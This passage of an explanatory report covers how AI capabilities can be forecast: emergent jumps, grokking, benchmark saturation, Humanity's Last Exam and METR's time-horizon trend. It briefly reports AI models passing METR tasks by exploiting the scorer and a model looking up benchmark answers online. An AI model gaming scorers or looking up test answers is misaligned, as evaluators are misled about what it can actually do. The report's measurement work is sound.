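The result is very sensitive to the threshold. If the gap T − E is 10 per cent smaller than a forecaster thought, the required model is 1.4 times as large as predicted if the exponent is 0.34, as in the Chinchilla study, and four times as large if it is 0.076, as OpenAI's researchers found in 2020.

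The figure of 2.2 is also of little use to anyone else, because the loss depends on the training text and on how the model splits it into tokens. Du and colleagues needed large models to find the threshold. In one part of the study, they trained 28 smaller models on up to 500 billion tokens each, and all of them scored close to chance on the four late tasks, so those models alone would not have revealed a threshold.

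### Sudden learning within one run

The jumps so far were on scaling curves. Training curves can jump too, and there researchers can look inside the network while it happens.

The best-studied example is grokking, which Power, Burda and colleagues first reported in *Grokking* (2022). A small network memorizes its training examples and fails on all others. Much later, with no change in the data, it begins to get the others right too, and soon makes almost no mistakes.

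*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains what happens during the wait. The network in the study learned addition modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours, so that 100 plus 20 is 7. It trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums. It memorized these early, but did well on the rest only after about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data.

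When they examined the trained network, they found that it represents each number as an angle on a circle and adds the angles. It does this on five circles at once, and the numbers go around each circle at a different speed. Each circle contributes a wave, cos(w(a + b − c)), for every possible answer c to the sum a + b, where w depends on the circle. All five waves peak at the correct answer and largely cancel out elsewhere.

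Nanda and colleagues call the five speeds key frequencies. Once they had identified them, they could use two measures to check how far earlier versions of the network had got. Restricted loss is the network's loss when they keep only the key frequencies in its output, and it falls as the clock method improves. Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples after they remove the key frequencies, and it rises when the network stops relying on memory.

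In the first 1,400 epochs of training, the network memorized the training examples. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400 it built the clock method, so restricted loss fell and excluded loss rose, while the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. Between epochs 9,400 and 14,000 it discarded the memorized answers, and the test loss suddenly dropped. Weight decay, which keeps shrinking the network's parameters during training, caused the switch from memorizing to the clock method, because the clock method works with smaller parameters.

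The new ability was therefore forming for 8,000 of the 9,400 epochs before the drop, or 85 per cent of that time. Nobody could have used this as a warning on the first run, because researchers needed the finished network to find the key frequencies. Nanda and colleagues also say that their measures cannot predict when the drop will come. They tracked the sum of the squared parameters too, which can be measured without knowing the final method. It also fell smoothly during the middle phase, but its fall does not indicate which ability will appear.

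Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) reached a similar result from theory in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*. Their networks had to learn a sparse parity. Given a string of, say, 50 random bits, a network had to report whether the number of ones among three particular bits was odd or even, without being told which three. There are 19,600 possible sets of three, and a guess with two of the three bits right predicts no better than a coin toss, so the error rate doesn't show when a guess is close. The training curves stayed flat for a long time and then dropped.

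Barak and colleagues proved for some network designs that training strengthens the connections to the right bits little by little from the start. Their analysis suggested a progress measure, the largest change in any parameter since training began, and it grew steadily while the error stayed flat. The network does not seem to be searching blindly until it gets lucky, because a blind search would sometimes succeed almost at once, and in a million trials none did. Barak and colleagues also proved that an idealized network with many input bits spends nearly all of its training time with an error of at least 49 per cent, so anyone who waited for the error rate to move would get almost no warning.

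It is uncertain how much of this applies to large language models. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on the kind of arithmetic task it was best known for. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the size of the parameters at the start of training determines whether grokking occurs. The long delay is thus partly a product of the set-up, but the suddenness is harder to remove. When Nanda and colleagues gave their network enough examples, the delay between memorizing and generalizing vanished, but the training and test losses still fell sharply together after a while.

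### How many jumps make a smooth curve

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation of how the overall loss could fall smoothly if networks learn individual skills abruptly. It supposes that a model's knowledge consists of separate pieces, called quanta. A quantum might be a fact or a simple procedure, and the model either has it or doesn't. Some quanta are useful far more often than others, and models learn the most useful ones first.

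Suppose that the k-th most useful quantum matters for a share of predictions proportional to 1/k^(1+α), where α is a positive constant, and that each quantum improves the predictions it applies to by the same amount. A model that has learned the first n quanta still makes avoidable errors on predictions that need the others. Adding up the shares of those remaining quanta gives an avoidable loss proportional to n^(−α), which is a power law. If the number of quanta a model can hold is proportional to its number of parameters, the avoidable loss is also a power law in the number of parameters.

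After a model has learned n quanta, the next one removes about α/n of the avoidable loss. If α is 0.4 and n is 100, that is 0.4 per cent. A model could therefore gain a new skill from one size to the next, and this would hardly change the loss curve.

Michaud and colleagues tested this with 500 artificial sparse-parity tasks like those of Barak and colleagues. They made the most common task about 6,000 times as common as the rarest. On each task, the loss stayed flat and then dropped. The drops came at different times, and the average loss over all 500 tasks followed a smooth power law.

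Michaud and colleagues found a less clear pattern in real language models. They followed the loss on individual tokens across Pythia models of increasing size. On some tokens the loss dropped at one size, but on most it fell at several. In their view, a token of the first kind depends on one quantum and most tokens depend on many. This is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because both sharp and gradual curves fit it. A later study, *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), found that the theory accurately predicts how fast loss falls with the number of parameters, but usually underestimates how fast it falls with training steps.

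If models learn the most useful skills first, different models should acquire abilities in a similar order, and a forecaster could use one model's history to predict which abilities another will acquire next. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) gives some support for this. It compared the order in which models reached a score of 0.5 on a range of tasks, and found an average rank correlation of 0.86 across 36 model pairs. The correlation fell to 0.53 when the threshold was half of each model's own best score.

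Abilities may appear in a similar order across models, but the timing is partly chance. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) compared Pythia models of several sizes, where models of the same size differed only in their random starting points. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. All ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million learned it, but some smaller models never did. The ability appeared at random points in training, though earlier on average in larger models. One small model's failure is therefore weak evidence that models of its size can't do the task.

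### Forecasting a jump before it happens

Like the hints that van Adrichem and colleagues used, fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of a particular task, can also produce a forecast from models that score at chance. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuned models begin to beat chance at a higher loss than models that only see a few examples in the prompt. The more examples the models are fine-tuned on, the higher that loss is.

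They described this shift with a formula,

E(D) = k × (log D)^a + C,

where D is the number of fine-tuning examples, E is the pretraining loss at which scores take off, and k, a and C are constants to fit. To forecast the take-off without fine-tuning, they reduced D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. They fitted the formula to saved copies of a model with 3 billion parameters, which scored at or near chance, and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion.

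| Test | How far ahead the forecast worked (multiple of compute) | Time, if compute grows fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.3 | 11 months |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9 | 10 months |
| CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical) | 2.3 | 6 months |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 1.9 | 5 months |

These figures, including the notice of almost a year, need some caution because Snell and colleagues counted a forecast as successful if it came within 0.1 of the loss at which scores actually took off. By the Chinchilla formula, lowering the loss by 0.1 at this scale takes about five times as much compute, so a forecast could miss by as much as the whole lead and still count as successful. Many of the actual errors were much smaller. On GSM8K, one forecast narrowly failed even though the forecasts on either side of it succeeded.

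No version of Meta's Llama 2 could solve more than a tiny fraction of APPS, a set of hard programming problems. Snell and colleagues also predicted that Llama 2 models would start to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. They could not check this forecast because the largest Llama 2 had 70 billion.

Forecasts extend further when the quantity being predicted is already changing. Patel and colleagues cite a 2025 method from Brandfonbrener and colleagues that predicts the loss on one dataset from the loss on another, over a roughly twentyfold increase in compute. Forecasts using hints covered a thousandfold increase, but hints, like fine-tuning, require solved examples of the task. Snell and colleagues doubt that fine-tuning on a single task will work as well for AI agents, which must combine many skills.

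The strictest test of early warning so far is *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026), which recorded each prediction before the data existed. The ability it tried to forecast was induction, which leads a model that has read "Ada Lovelace" to expect "Lovelace" the next time it reads "Ada". Earlier research had shown that induction depends on a simpler component, a previous-token head, which gives the model access to the word before each word. In 30 small models with identical settings, the time this head formed predicted the time induction appeared, with a rank correlation of 0.977. The typical lead was 975 training steps, about 15 per cent of the run, which would be about two weeks in a three-month run.

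Howe also tried to make the method fail, using an artificial language where the previous word was useful for another reason. The component formed in ten runs that could not develop induction, and the simple rule raised a false alarm in all ten. A stricter rule that required further signs of the mechanism raised no false alarms. The result applies to small models and to abilities whose forerunner is already known.

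### Who had the right measure in time?

Each of these jumps had some quantity that moved first. The studies differ in when researchers knew what to look at.

| Study | Ability | Quantity that moved first | When researchers had it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schaeffer and colleagues | Arithmetic in GPT-3 | Number of correct digits | After the jump |
| Du and colleagues | Exams and mathematics problems | Pretraining loss, nearing a threshold | After the jump |
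| Nanda and colleagues | Addition modulo 113 | Restricted and excluded loss | After the jump, from the finished network |
| Barak and colleagues | Sparse parity | Largest change in any parameter | After others had seen such jumps, from theory |
| Snell and colleagues | Four language tests | Scores after fine-tuning | Tested on jumps that had already happened |
| Howe | Induction in small models | A simpler component | Before the jump |

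Researchers had the measure in advance in one of the six cases, and found or tested it afterwards in the other five. That is not an estimate of how often future jumps will come with warning, because researchers tend to study the jumps that surprised them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* likewise notes that researchers typically derive progress measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages of training. Even the measure that researchers had in advance relied on years of work on how finished models perform induction.

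A measure found after an ability jumps in one model can still give warning when the same ability develops in another. Howe's forecasts worked this way. This helps a developer who trains many similar models, but not with the first model to have an ability. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) expresses hope that future research will find the levels of loss at which abilities such as strategic planning tend to appear, which would let developers prepare for them during training. No one has yet shown this for a leading company's model.

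A developer worried about a 30-step cyberattack can break the attack into steps now and measure how often its current models get each step right, without waiting for a model to complete the whole attack. It can treat 90 per cent success on each step as an alarm, even though a model at that level would still fail the complete attack 96 times in 100. In 2022 Wei and colleagues listed dozens of BIG-Bench tasks on which the largest models were still guessing. They called these tasks prime candidates for the next jumps but could not tell which would come first.

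## What does benchmark saturation say about the pace of progress?

Benchmark saturation alone is very weak evidence about the pace of progress. Scores cannot pass 100 per cent, so they have to level off even if models keep improving at the same pace. They also stay near zero until models come fairly close to answering the questions. The length of the steep part in between depends on the choice of questions as well as the speed of progress.

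### Why steady progress draws an S

Elo ratings also work when the opponent is a question, with the question's rating representing its difficulty. Suppose the best model's ability rises by 400 points every year indefinitely. Its odds of answering any given question correctly then grow tenfold each year. If it gets a question right half the time today, its probability of getting it right in t years is 1/(1 + 10^(−t)), a logistic S-curve that levels off only because a probability cannot exceed 1.

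A test score is the average of these chances over all the questions. The score rises for longer on a wide test, with difficulties spread evenly over 2,000 points, than on a narrow test, where every question is equally difficult. The chances all rise together on the narrow test, but on the wide test the best models master the easy questions years before they make any progress on the hard ones.

| Years before or after the score reaches 50% | Score on the narrow test | Score on the wide test |
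|---|---|---|
| 3 before | 0.1% | 2% |
| 2 before | 1% | 12% |
| 1 before | 9% | 30% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 after | 91% | 70% |
| 2 after | 99% | 88% |
| 3 after | 99.9% | 98% |

Scores take 1.9 years to rise from 10 to 90 per cent on the narrow test and 4.3 years on the wide test. On a test with difficulties spread over 4,000 points, the same rise would take 8.1 years. Someone who watched only the narrow test would see yearly gains of about 1, 8, 41, 41, 8 and 1 percentage points, and could easily conclude that AI had boomed and then stalled, even though ability rose by 400 points in each of those years.

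### Linking many tests into one scale

Examiners have long had a way to compare students who sat different papers. Item-response theory gives each student an ability and each question a difficulty, and estimates both from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, adapted the idea to AI by treating a whole benchmark as if it were one question. This is the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. The expected score of model m on benchmark b is

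score = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

A model whose capability C_m equals the benchmark's difficulty D_b should score 50 per cent. The slope α_b reflects how widely the benchmark's tasks differ in difficulty. A benchmark whose tasks are similar in difficulty has a steep slope, and Epoch AI notes that such benchmarks are likely to saturate quickly.

Models that have taken more than one test link those tests on a common scale. Suppose an old model scored 50 per cent on an easy test and a new model scored 50 per cent on a hard one, and neither took the other's test. A third model took both and scored 90 per cent on the easy test and 10 per cent on the hard one. If both slopes are 1, the third model is 2.2 units above the easy test and 2.2 below the hard one, so the tests are 4.4 units apart. The new model is therefore 4.4 units ahead of the old one.

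Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. They adjusted the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores were as close as possible to the real ones. To fix the scale, they set one benchmark's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. The published index uses a different scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

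The calculation uses no dates or compute figures, but the capability of the best models still rose in a roughly straight line, by 0.55 units a year (95 per cent confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). Dozens of benchmarks could thus each flatten out while overall progress stayed steady. Capability on this scale closely tracks the logarithm of the time horizon, so steady gains correspond to exponential growth in the length of tasks that models can complete.

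More recent data suggest two straight lines instead of one. Epoch AI finds that the best models without a reasoning stage gained 6 points a year on the published index, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the record has risen by 14 points a year. Epoch AI's earlier analysis, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, put the change in April 2024 and found that the pace had nearly doubled. In the data of 1 September 2026, the highest score is 162.5, for Claude Fable 5, which was released that June. Extending the second line gives about 169 for early December. The 90 per cent interval around Claude Fable 5's score is more than 6 points wide, or about five and a half months of progress at the current pace.

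Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, including the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, and this weakness in the index matters for forecasts. Few models have yet done well on these benchmarks, so most of the available scores lie on the flat bottom of the curve, where they provide little information about how hard the test is.

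A single number also doesn't show where a model specialises. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark, and several did worse than predicted on one that uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Epoch AI adds that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

### How many benchmarks have flattened?

The largest survey predates ChatGPT. In *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) collected results for 3,765 language and image processing benchmarks, only about half of which had results from three or more dates. For 654 of the better-documented benchmarks, they used a clustering algorithm to sort 1,079 curves of record scores over time by shape.

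| Shape of the record | Curves | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early gains, then little change | 378 | 35% |
| Little change, then a burst | 241 | 22% |

The last row shows that more than a fifth of the curves stayed low for much of their history and then rose sharply, so a flat record is not a reliable forecast. A record can also stop rising for reasons unrelated to a ceiling. Ott and colleagues point out that the technology may have stalled, or researchers may have lost interest in the benchmark and stopped submitting results.

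*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) studied 60 popular text benchmarks for language models. The paper calls a benchmark saturated if its top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the best achievable score. It measures saturation as exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the margin of error. The result is 1 when the models are tied and falls towards 0 as they separate. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 scored at least 0.7, which the paper classes as high or very high saturation.

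That count depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculated the margin of error. To keep very large tests from dominating, they treated each test as if it had only the square root of its real number of questions. If the best model scores 92 per cent on a 10,000-question test and the fifth-best scores 90, their formula treats the test as having 100 questions and gives 0.78, which counts as saturated. With all 10,000 questions, the formula gives practically zero, because a two-point gap is then far too large to be chance. When they tried the full number of questions, only 18 per cent of the benchmarks stayed in the same band out of five, although the ranking from least to most saturated barely changed. The study is therefore a better guide to which benchmarks are most saturated than to how many are.

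Saturation also doesn't show that models have mastered 29 kinds of task. Akhtar and colleagues use the best score so far as a stand-in for the ceiling, so a benchmark with five models stuck at 30 per cent would also count as highly saturated. Scores on such a benchmark could start rising again with a new kind of model.

Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9 per cent were saturated, compared with 54.5 per cent of those more than five years old, and the trend with age was not statistically significant. Tests with more questions and tests written by experts were saturated less often. Keeping the questions secret made no visible difference, though only four benchmarks had secret questions.

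AI models can saturate individual benchmarks very quickly. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) notes that models passed human performance on SuperGLUE, a test of language understanding, within 18 months of its introduction. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that accuracy on OSWorld, which asks AI agents to operate a computer, rose from roughly 12 to 66.3 per cent, within six percentage points of human performance. The report concludes that tests meant to stay challenging for years now saturate in months.

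Such short lifetimes are weak evidence that AI is speeding up, though people often cite them as proof. In the example above, one test took more than twice as long to saturate as the other, even though ability rose at the same pace. If newer benchmarks cover a narrower range of difficulty than older ones, they will saturate sooner even without acceleration. The ECI is a better guide because it estimates a separate slope for each benchmark.

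### Humanity's Last Exam

The best-known recent example is Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 difficult questions from across mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI made it to replace easier tests that models had nearly mastered. The paper that introduced it, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), reports that OpenAI's o1 scored 8.0 per cent. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported that the model of that name scored 74.2 per cent on HLE.

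The two figures are not quite comparable, because Claude Fable 5.2 could use tools such as web search. In a summary of Anthropic's tests, also titled *Humanity's Last Exam*, an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, scored 56.8 per cent without tools and 64.7 per cent with them. Most of the climb since early 2025 therefore does not depend on tools.

Treating HLE as a narrow test gives a rough idea of what the climb means. Going from 8 to 74.2 per cent multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 33. An earlier 33-fold increase in the odds would have raised the score from 0.3 to 8 per cent, and a further one would raise it from 74.2 to 99 per cent. Three equal steps in ability would thus add 8 points, then 66, then 25. Models that improve at a constant rate could produce both HLE's rapid two-year rise and the slowdown that will probably follow.

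The low starting point was deliberate. Contributors first tried their questions on leading models, and HLE's makers accepted only those that the models failed. Of about 70,000 attempts, 13,000 went on to human reviewers, who helped reduce them to the final 2,500. Other designers also aim for low initial scores. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that the best models score between 0.1 and 10 per cent when a benchmark is released, since one on which they already score 80 per cent is useless for tracking progress. Ofir Press, who created the coding benchmark SWE-bench, goes further and suggests questions so hard that models would still score zero after a threefold improvement.

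This practice makes sense for designers but distorts the picture of progress. A test built from the failures of current models must start near the bottom of its S-curve, so the steepest part comes next if models improve at all. The first few percentage points can even come without any improvement in the models. A model that answers a question correctly one time in five will usually fail it during selection but still get it right one time in five afterwards. Phan and colleagues therefore warn that small changes near zero are not strong evidence of progress. They also thought it plausible that models would pass 50 per cent by the end of 2025. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the leading score in April 2026 as 44.7 per cent, so they had the pace about right.

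### Wrong answers, leaked questions and targeted training

A benchmark's real ceiling is often below 100 per cent because some of its official answers are wrong, so scores flatten sooner than true accuracy does. If one answer in ten is wrong, a model's score rises only from 81 to 89 per cent when its true accuracy improves from 90 to 99 per cent.

Selecting questions that models fail raises the share with wrong official answers. When the official answer is wrong, a model that gives the right one is marked wrong, so the question passes the filter. If 3 per cent of the 70,000 HLE attempts had a wrong official answer, nearly all of those 2,100 questions would have passed, making up about 16 per cent of the 13,000 that reached reviewers.

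Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts and several models check all 2,500 HLE questions for *HLE-Verified*. They accepted 668 unchanged, repaired 1,143, and could not settle the other 689, in some cases because experts disagreed. Eight leading models scored an average of 7 to 10 points higher on the corrected version, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions whose wording or answer had been wrong.

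Some of the questions that Zhai and colleagues repaired probably had usable official answers already. Claude Fable 5.2's score corresponds to about 1,855 correct answers on the full set. Even if it got every accepted and unsettled question right, at least about 500 of its correct answers must have come from the repaired questions. If the official answers to those questions were wrong, the model had somehow learned them.

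Published error rates also need careful reading. Stanford HAI reports invalid-question rates from 2 per cent on one mathematics test to 42 per cent on the school-mathematics set GSM8K. But its chart plots "Precision@50", which normally means the share of the 50 most suspicious questions that turned out to be faulty. If that is the meaning here, reviewers confirmed 21 faulty questions among 50 that a statistical method had picked out, and the 42 per cent figure gives little information about the other questions in GSM8K.

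Contamination, in which a model has seen the test questions during training, can make a curve climb steeply without a matching gain in ability. Web search creates a similar problem because a model may find the answers online. When Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on HLE, it blocked websites known to discuss the benchmark. It also had another model read the transcripts, and marked answers wrong if Mythos Preview had evidently looked them up.

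Targeted training is harder to judge. Stanford HAI reports that critics accused Meta in 2025 of using specialised variants of its Llama 4 model to climb a public leaderboard, and of possibly training on test data, which Meta disputed. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that scores on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflected whether a model had trained on the software projects in the test. Such scores exaggerate progress in programming as a whole. But if a company trains a model on tasks that merely resemble the test, the model may become better at that kind of work, and an ability gained this way is as useful or dangerous as any other.

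### Two ways to misread a flat line

When scores level off near the top of a benchmark, progress can appear to have slowed. In Lee's history of MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects, GPT-3 scored 43.9 per cent in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4 per cent in 2023. GPT-4.1 reached only 90.2 per cent in 2025, so two years of work appeared to have added less than four points. Developers then stopped reporting the test.

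MMLU has four answer choices, so guessing earns 25 per cent. About 6.5 per cent of its questions contain errors, which puts the practical ceiling near 93 per cent. GPT-4 had already covered 90 per cent of the distance between those limits, leaving little room for later models to score higher. On the ECI, which includes harder tests, GPT-4.1 scores 11 points above GPT-4. Anyone who relied on MMLU for warning would have become less concerned just as the first reasoning models arrived.

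Scores that stay at zero don't show whether an ability is close or far away. On a narrow test of 100 questions, the best model would have a 90 per cent chance of scoring zero three years before the halfway point, and still a 37 per cent chance two years before it. When the best model scores zero, the halfway point could therefore be two years away or twenty. Once the score in this example reaches 9 per cent, it rises to 91 per cent within two years.

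Both mistakes have the same mathematical source. In item-response theory, the information that one question gives about a model's ability is proportional to P × (1 − P), where P is the model's chance of getting it right. That product is 0.25 when P is 50 per cent and about 0.01 when P is 1 or 99 per cent. At either of those extremes, testers would need about 25 times as many questions to measure ability as precisely as they could at 50 per cent.

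A test with a wide range of difficulty gives earlier warning. In the first example, the score on the narrow test reaches 5 per cent only 1.3 years before it reaches 50 per cent. The score on the wide test reaches 5 per cent 2.6 years before ability reaches that same level, because scores on its easier questions start to rise while scores on the harder ones are still zero.

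## How fast has the length of tasks AI can do grown?

In 2023 the best AI systems could complete about half of the software tasks that take a person a few minutes. By late 2026 they could complete about half of those that take about a working week. METR calls this task length the time horizon, and its plot of the time horizon is probably the best-known historical trend in AI. The growth has been close to exponential, and the doubling time fell from about seven months in the first version of the plot to about 3.6 months in the latest. The trend is much better established than the time horizon measured for any single new system.

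### Timing people and testing models

METR starts with a set of tasks, such as writing a function or training a program to classify data. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. Each task comes with full instructions and an automatic scorer. It must also be hard to divide among many workers, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes another fault.

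METR then pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a statistical re-analysis of METR's data, describes this step. About four people typically attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. If one person succeeds in one hour and another in four, the length is two hours. For 29 per cent of the tasks, METR had no valid timings, for instance because too few people succeeded, and used an expert's figure instead.

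Like the AI, these professionals start with no knowledge of the project. METR therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that would take a new employee or a freelancer two hours. Someone who already knew the project would probably finish sooner.

Next, METR gives an AI model the same instructions and the tools it needs, and runs it six times on each task. Reviewers look for runs in which the model passed by exploiting the scorer, and correct those scores. The time the model takes does not count. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon does not mean a model can work alone for two hours.

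### Reading a horizon off the curve

For each model, METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log2(t).

Here p is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person t minutes. The constant α reflects how capable the model is, and β reflects how quickly its chances fall as tasks get longer. When p is 50 per cent, the left side is zero, so the 50 per cent horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes.

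*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes two points on the curve for OpenAI's GPT-5 from METR's original measurements. GPT-5 had a 50 per cent chance of success on tasks of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80 per cent chance on tasks of 25 minutes. Those chances are even odds and odds of four to one, so the natural logarithm of the odds falls by 1.39 between 25 and 137 minutes. That interval is 2.45 doublings, so β is 1.39/2.45, or about 0.565. Each doubling of task length therefore divides GPT-5's odds of success by 1.76, which lets us calculate the rest of the curve.

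| Time the task takes a person | GPT-5's chance of completing it |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

The curve falls slowly as tasks get longer. It predicts that GPT-5 will complete about a quarter of eight-hour tasks, but it puts the model's 99 per cent horizon at only 29 seconds. METR does not report 99 per cent horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short. It expects them to follow a similar trend, since the 50 and 80 per cent horizons have risen together. That is a reasonable guess, but nobody has tested it, and whether it is right matters for any job in which one failure in five is too many.

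A 50 per cent chance of success is an average across tasks, so the chance on a single task can be much higher or lower. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR then plots the 50 per cent horizons on a logarithmic scale against the models' release dates and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR estimates the horizons without using release dates, so the method does not force the points into a line. For models released between 2019 and March 2025, METR found that exponential growth fitted much better than linear or hyperbolic growth, although Ge and colleagues have since fitted an S-curve.

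### From seven months to less than four

Kwa and colleagues based the seven-month doubling time they published in March 2025 on 170 tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) enlarged the set to 228 and raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The doubling time depends on which tasks and models are included in the fit. The table gives doubling times in days, with 95 per cent confidence intervals where METR reports them.

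| Models included | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 (162 to 223) | 196 |
| Since 2023 | 165 (129 to 211) | 131 (107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

METR describes 196 days as seven months, though it is closer to six and a half. The two figures in the first row agree partly because the new version reuses the original measurements for the oldest models, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

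The starting year makes the biggest difference, but the choice of tasks matters too. For models since 2023, the new tasks shortened the estimated doubling time from 165 days to 131, or about a quarter more doublings per year. The two fits use mostly the same models, but the new tasks lowered the estimates for older models and raised those for newer ones.

| Model | Horizon on original tasks (95% interval) | Horizon on Time Horizon 1.1 tasks (95% interval) |
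|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, first version | 5.4 minutes (2.5 to 10.3) | 3.5 minutes (1.6 to 6.9) |
| o3 | 1.6 hours (0.8 to 2.8) | 2.0 hours (1.2 to 3.4) |
| GPT-5 | 2.3 hours (1.1 to 4.7) | 3.6 hours (2.0 to 8.0) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.8 hours (1.8 to 21) | 5.3 hours (2.8 to 12) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | not measured | 12 hours (5.3 to 66) |

Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 54 times as long as GPT-4's on the original tasks and 91 times as long on the new ones. METR thinks the added tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, because it has no rigid rule for selecting them. A change of a fifth in the doubling time between versions is therefore weak evidence that AI progress itself has changed speed.

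The 20 November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues added tasks estimated to take humans much longer, along with more open-ended ones. It found a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or 110 days, which means roughly tenfold growth a year. This doubling time falls between the January figures for models since 2023 and since 2024, so the update looks more like a continuation of the recent pace than a new acceleration. *METR time horizons*, a commentary on the January version, also put growth at about ten times a year, up from about three times before 2024. It predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing budgets, but the November figure shows no sign of a slowdown yet.

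*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, or roughly 40 hours. In January 2026, Cotra calculated that the long-run trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. The trend was therefore about one doubling too low after less than a year, though the two figures come from different sets of tasks.

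### Do equal multiples mean equal progress?

On a logarithmic scale, the step from 3 minutes to 30 is as large as the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so readers naturally assume that the two represent equal progress. METR makes the same assumption in its formula, which treats a task's difficulty for AI as a linear function of the logarithm of the time a human takes to do it.

Nguyen and Fithian tested the assumption on METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced the straight line with a flexible curve that can rise at different speeds but never fall, and used the same curve for every system. In a second model, they also estimated each task's difficulty separately, mainly from which systems could do it, and compared that estimate with how long the task takes humans.

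Tasks that take people longer were harder over most of the range, but difficulty barely changed between 2 and 30 minutes. A system that can do half of the three-minute tasks is therefore close to doing half of the thirty-minute ones. Going from thirty minutes to five hours, another tenfold increase, requires much more improvement. Some of the rapid rise in horizons during the GPT-4 period, when they were a few minutes long, therefore reflected less progress than it appeared to.

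The new curves predicted results on tasks left out of the fit better than the straight line did on all twelve of Nguyen and Fithian's measures. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and for some of these the new horizon estimate fell outside METR's 95 per cent interval. The old and new curves are nearly the same for the strongest systems, so the correction changes earlier estimates in the trend more than the latest ones.

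Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential rise. Their second model also gives each system an ability score that does not use human time. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons did. METR's plot thus seems to track ability on software tasks well, but its conversion of that ability into minutes and hours is doubtful.

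METR had studied some of these choices itself, including in a March 2026 analysis in its *Notes*, where Alexander Barry examined how modelling assumptions affect the estimates. One of his variations gave every AI system the same slope β, and according to Nguyen and Fithian it predicted unseen results better than METR's standard method. Barry also tried flexible curves, but they did no better than the shared slope, probably because each system had its own curve and there was too little data to fit each one. In January 2026, Thomas Kwa wrote a note on the limitations of time horizons in response to common misreadings.

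### Errors in the human times

METR's fit treats the length of each task as exactly known, even when it comes from a few people or an expert's estimate. When ErnestScribbler carried the uncertainty in these times through the whole calculation, the confidence intervals for the horizons became 14 per cent wider. METR also averages only the times of people who finished, although somebody who gives up after six hours has shown that the task can take more than six hours. Counting these failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent.

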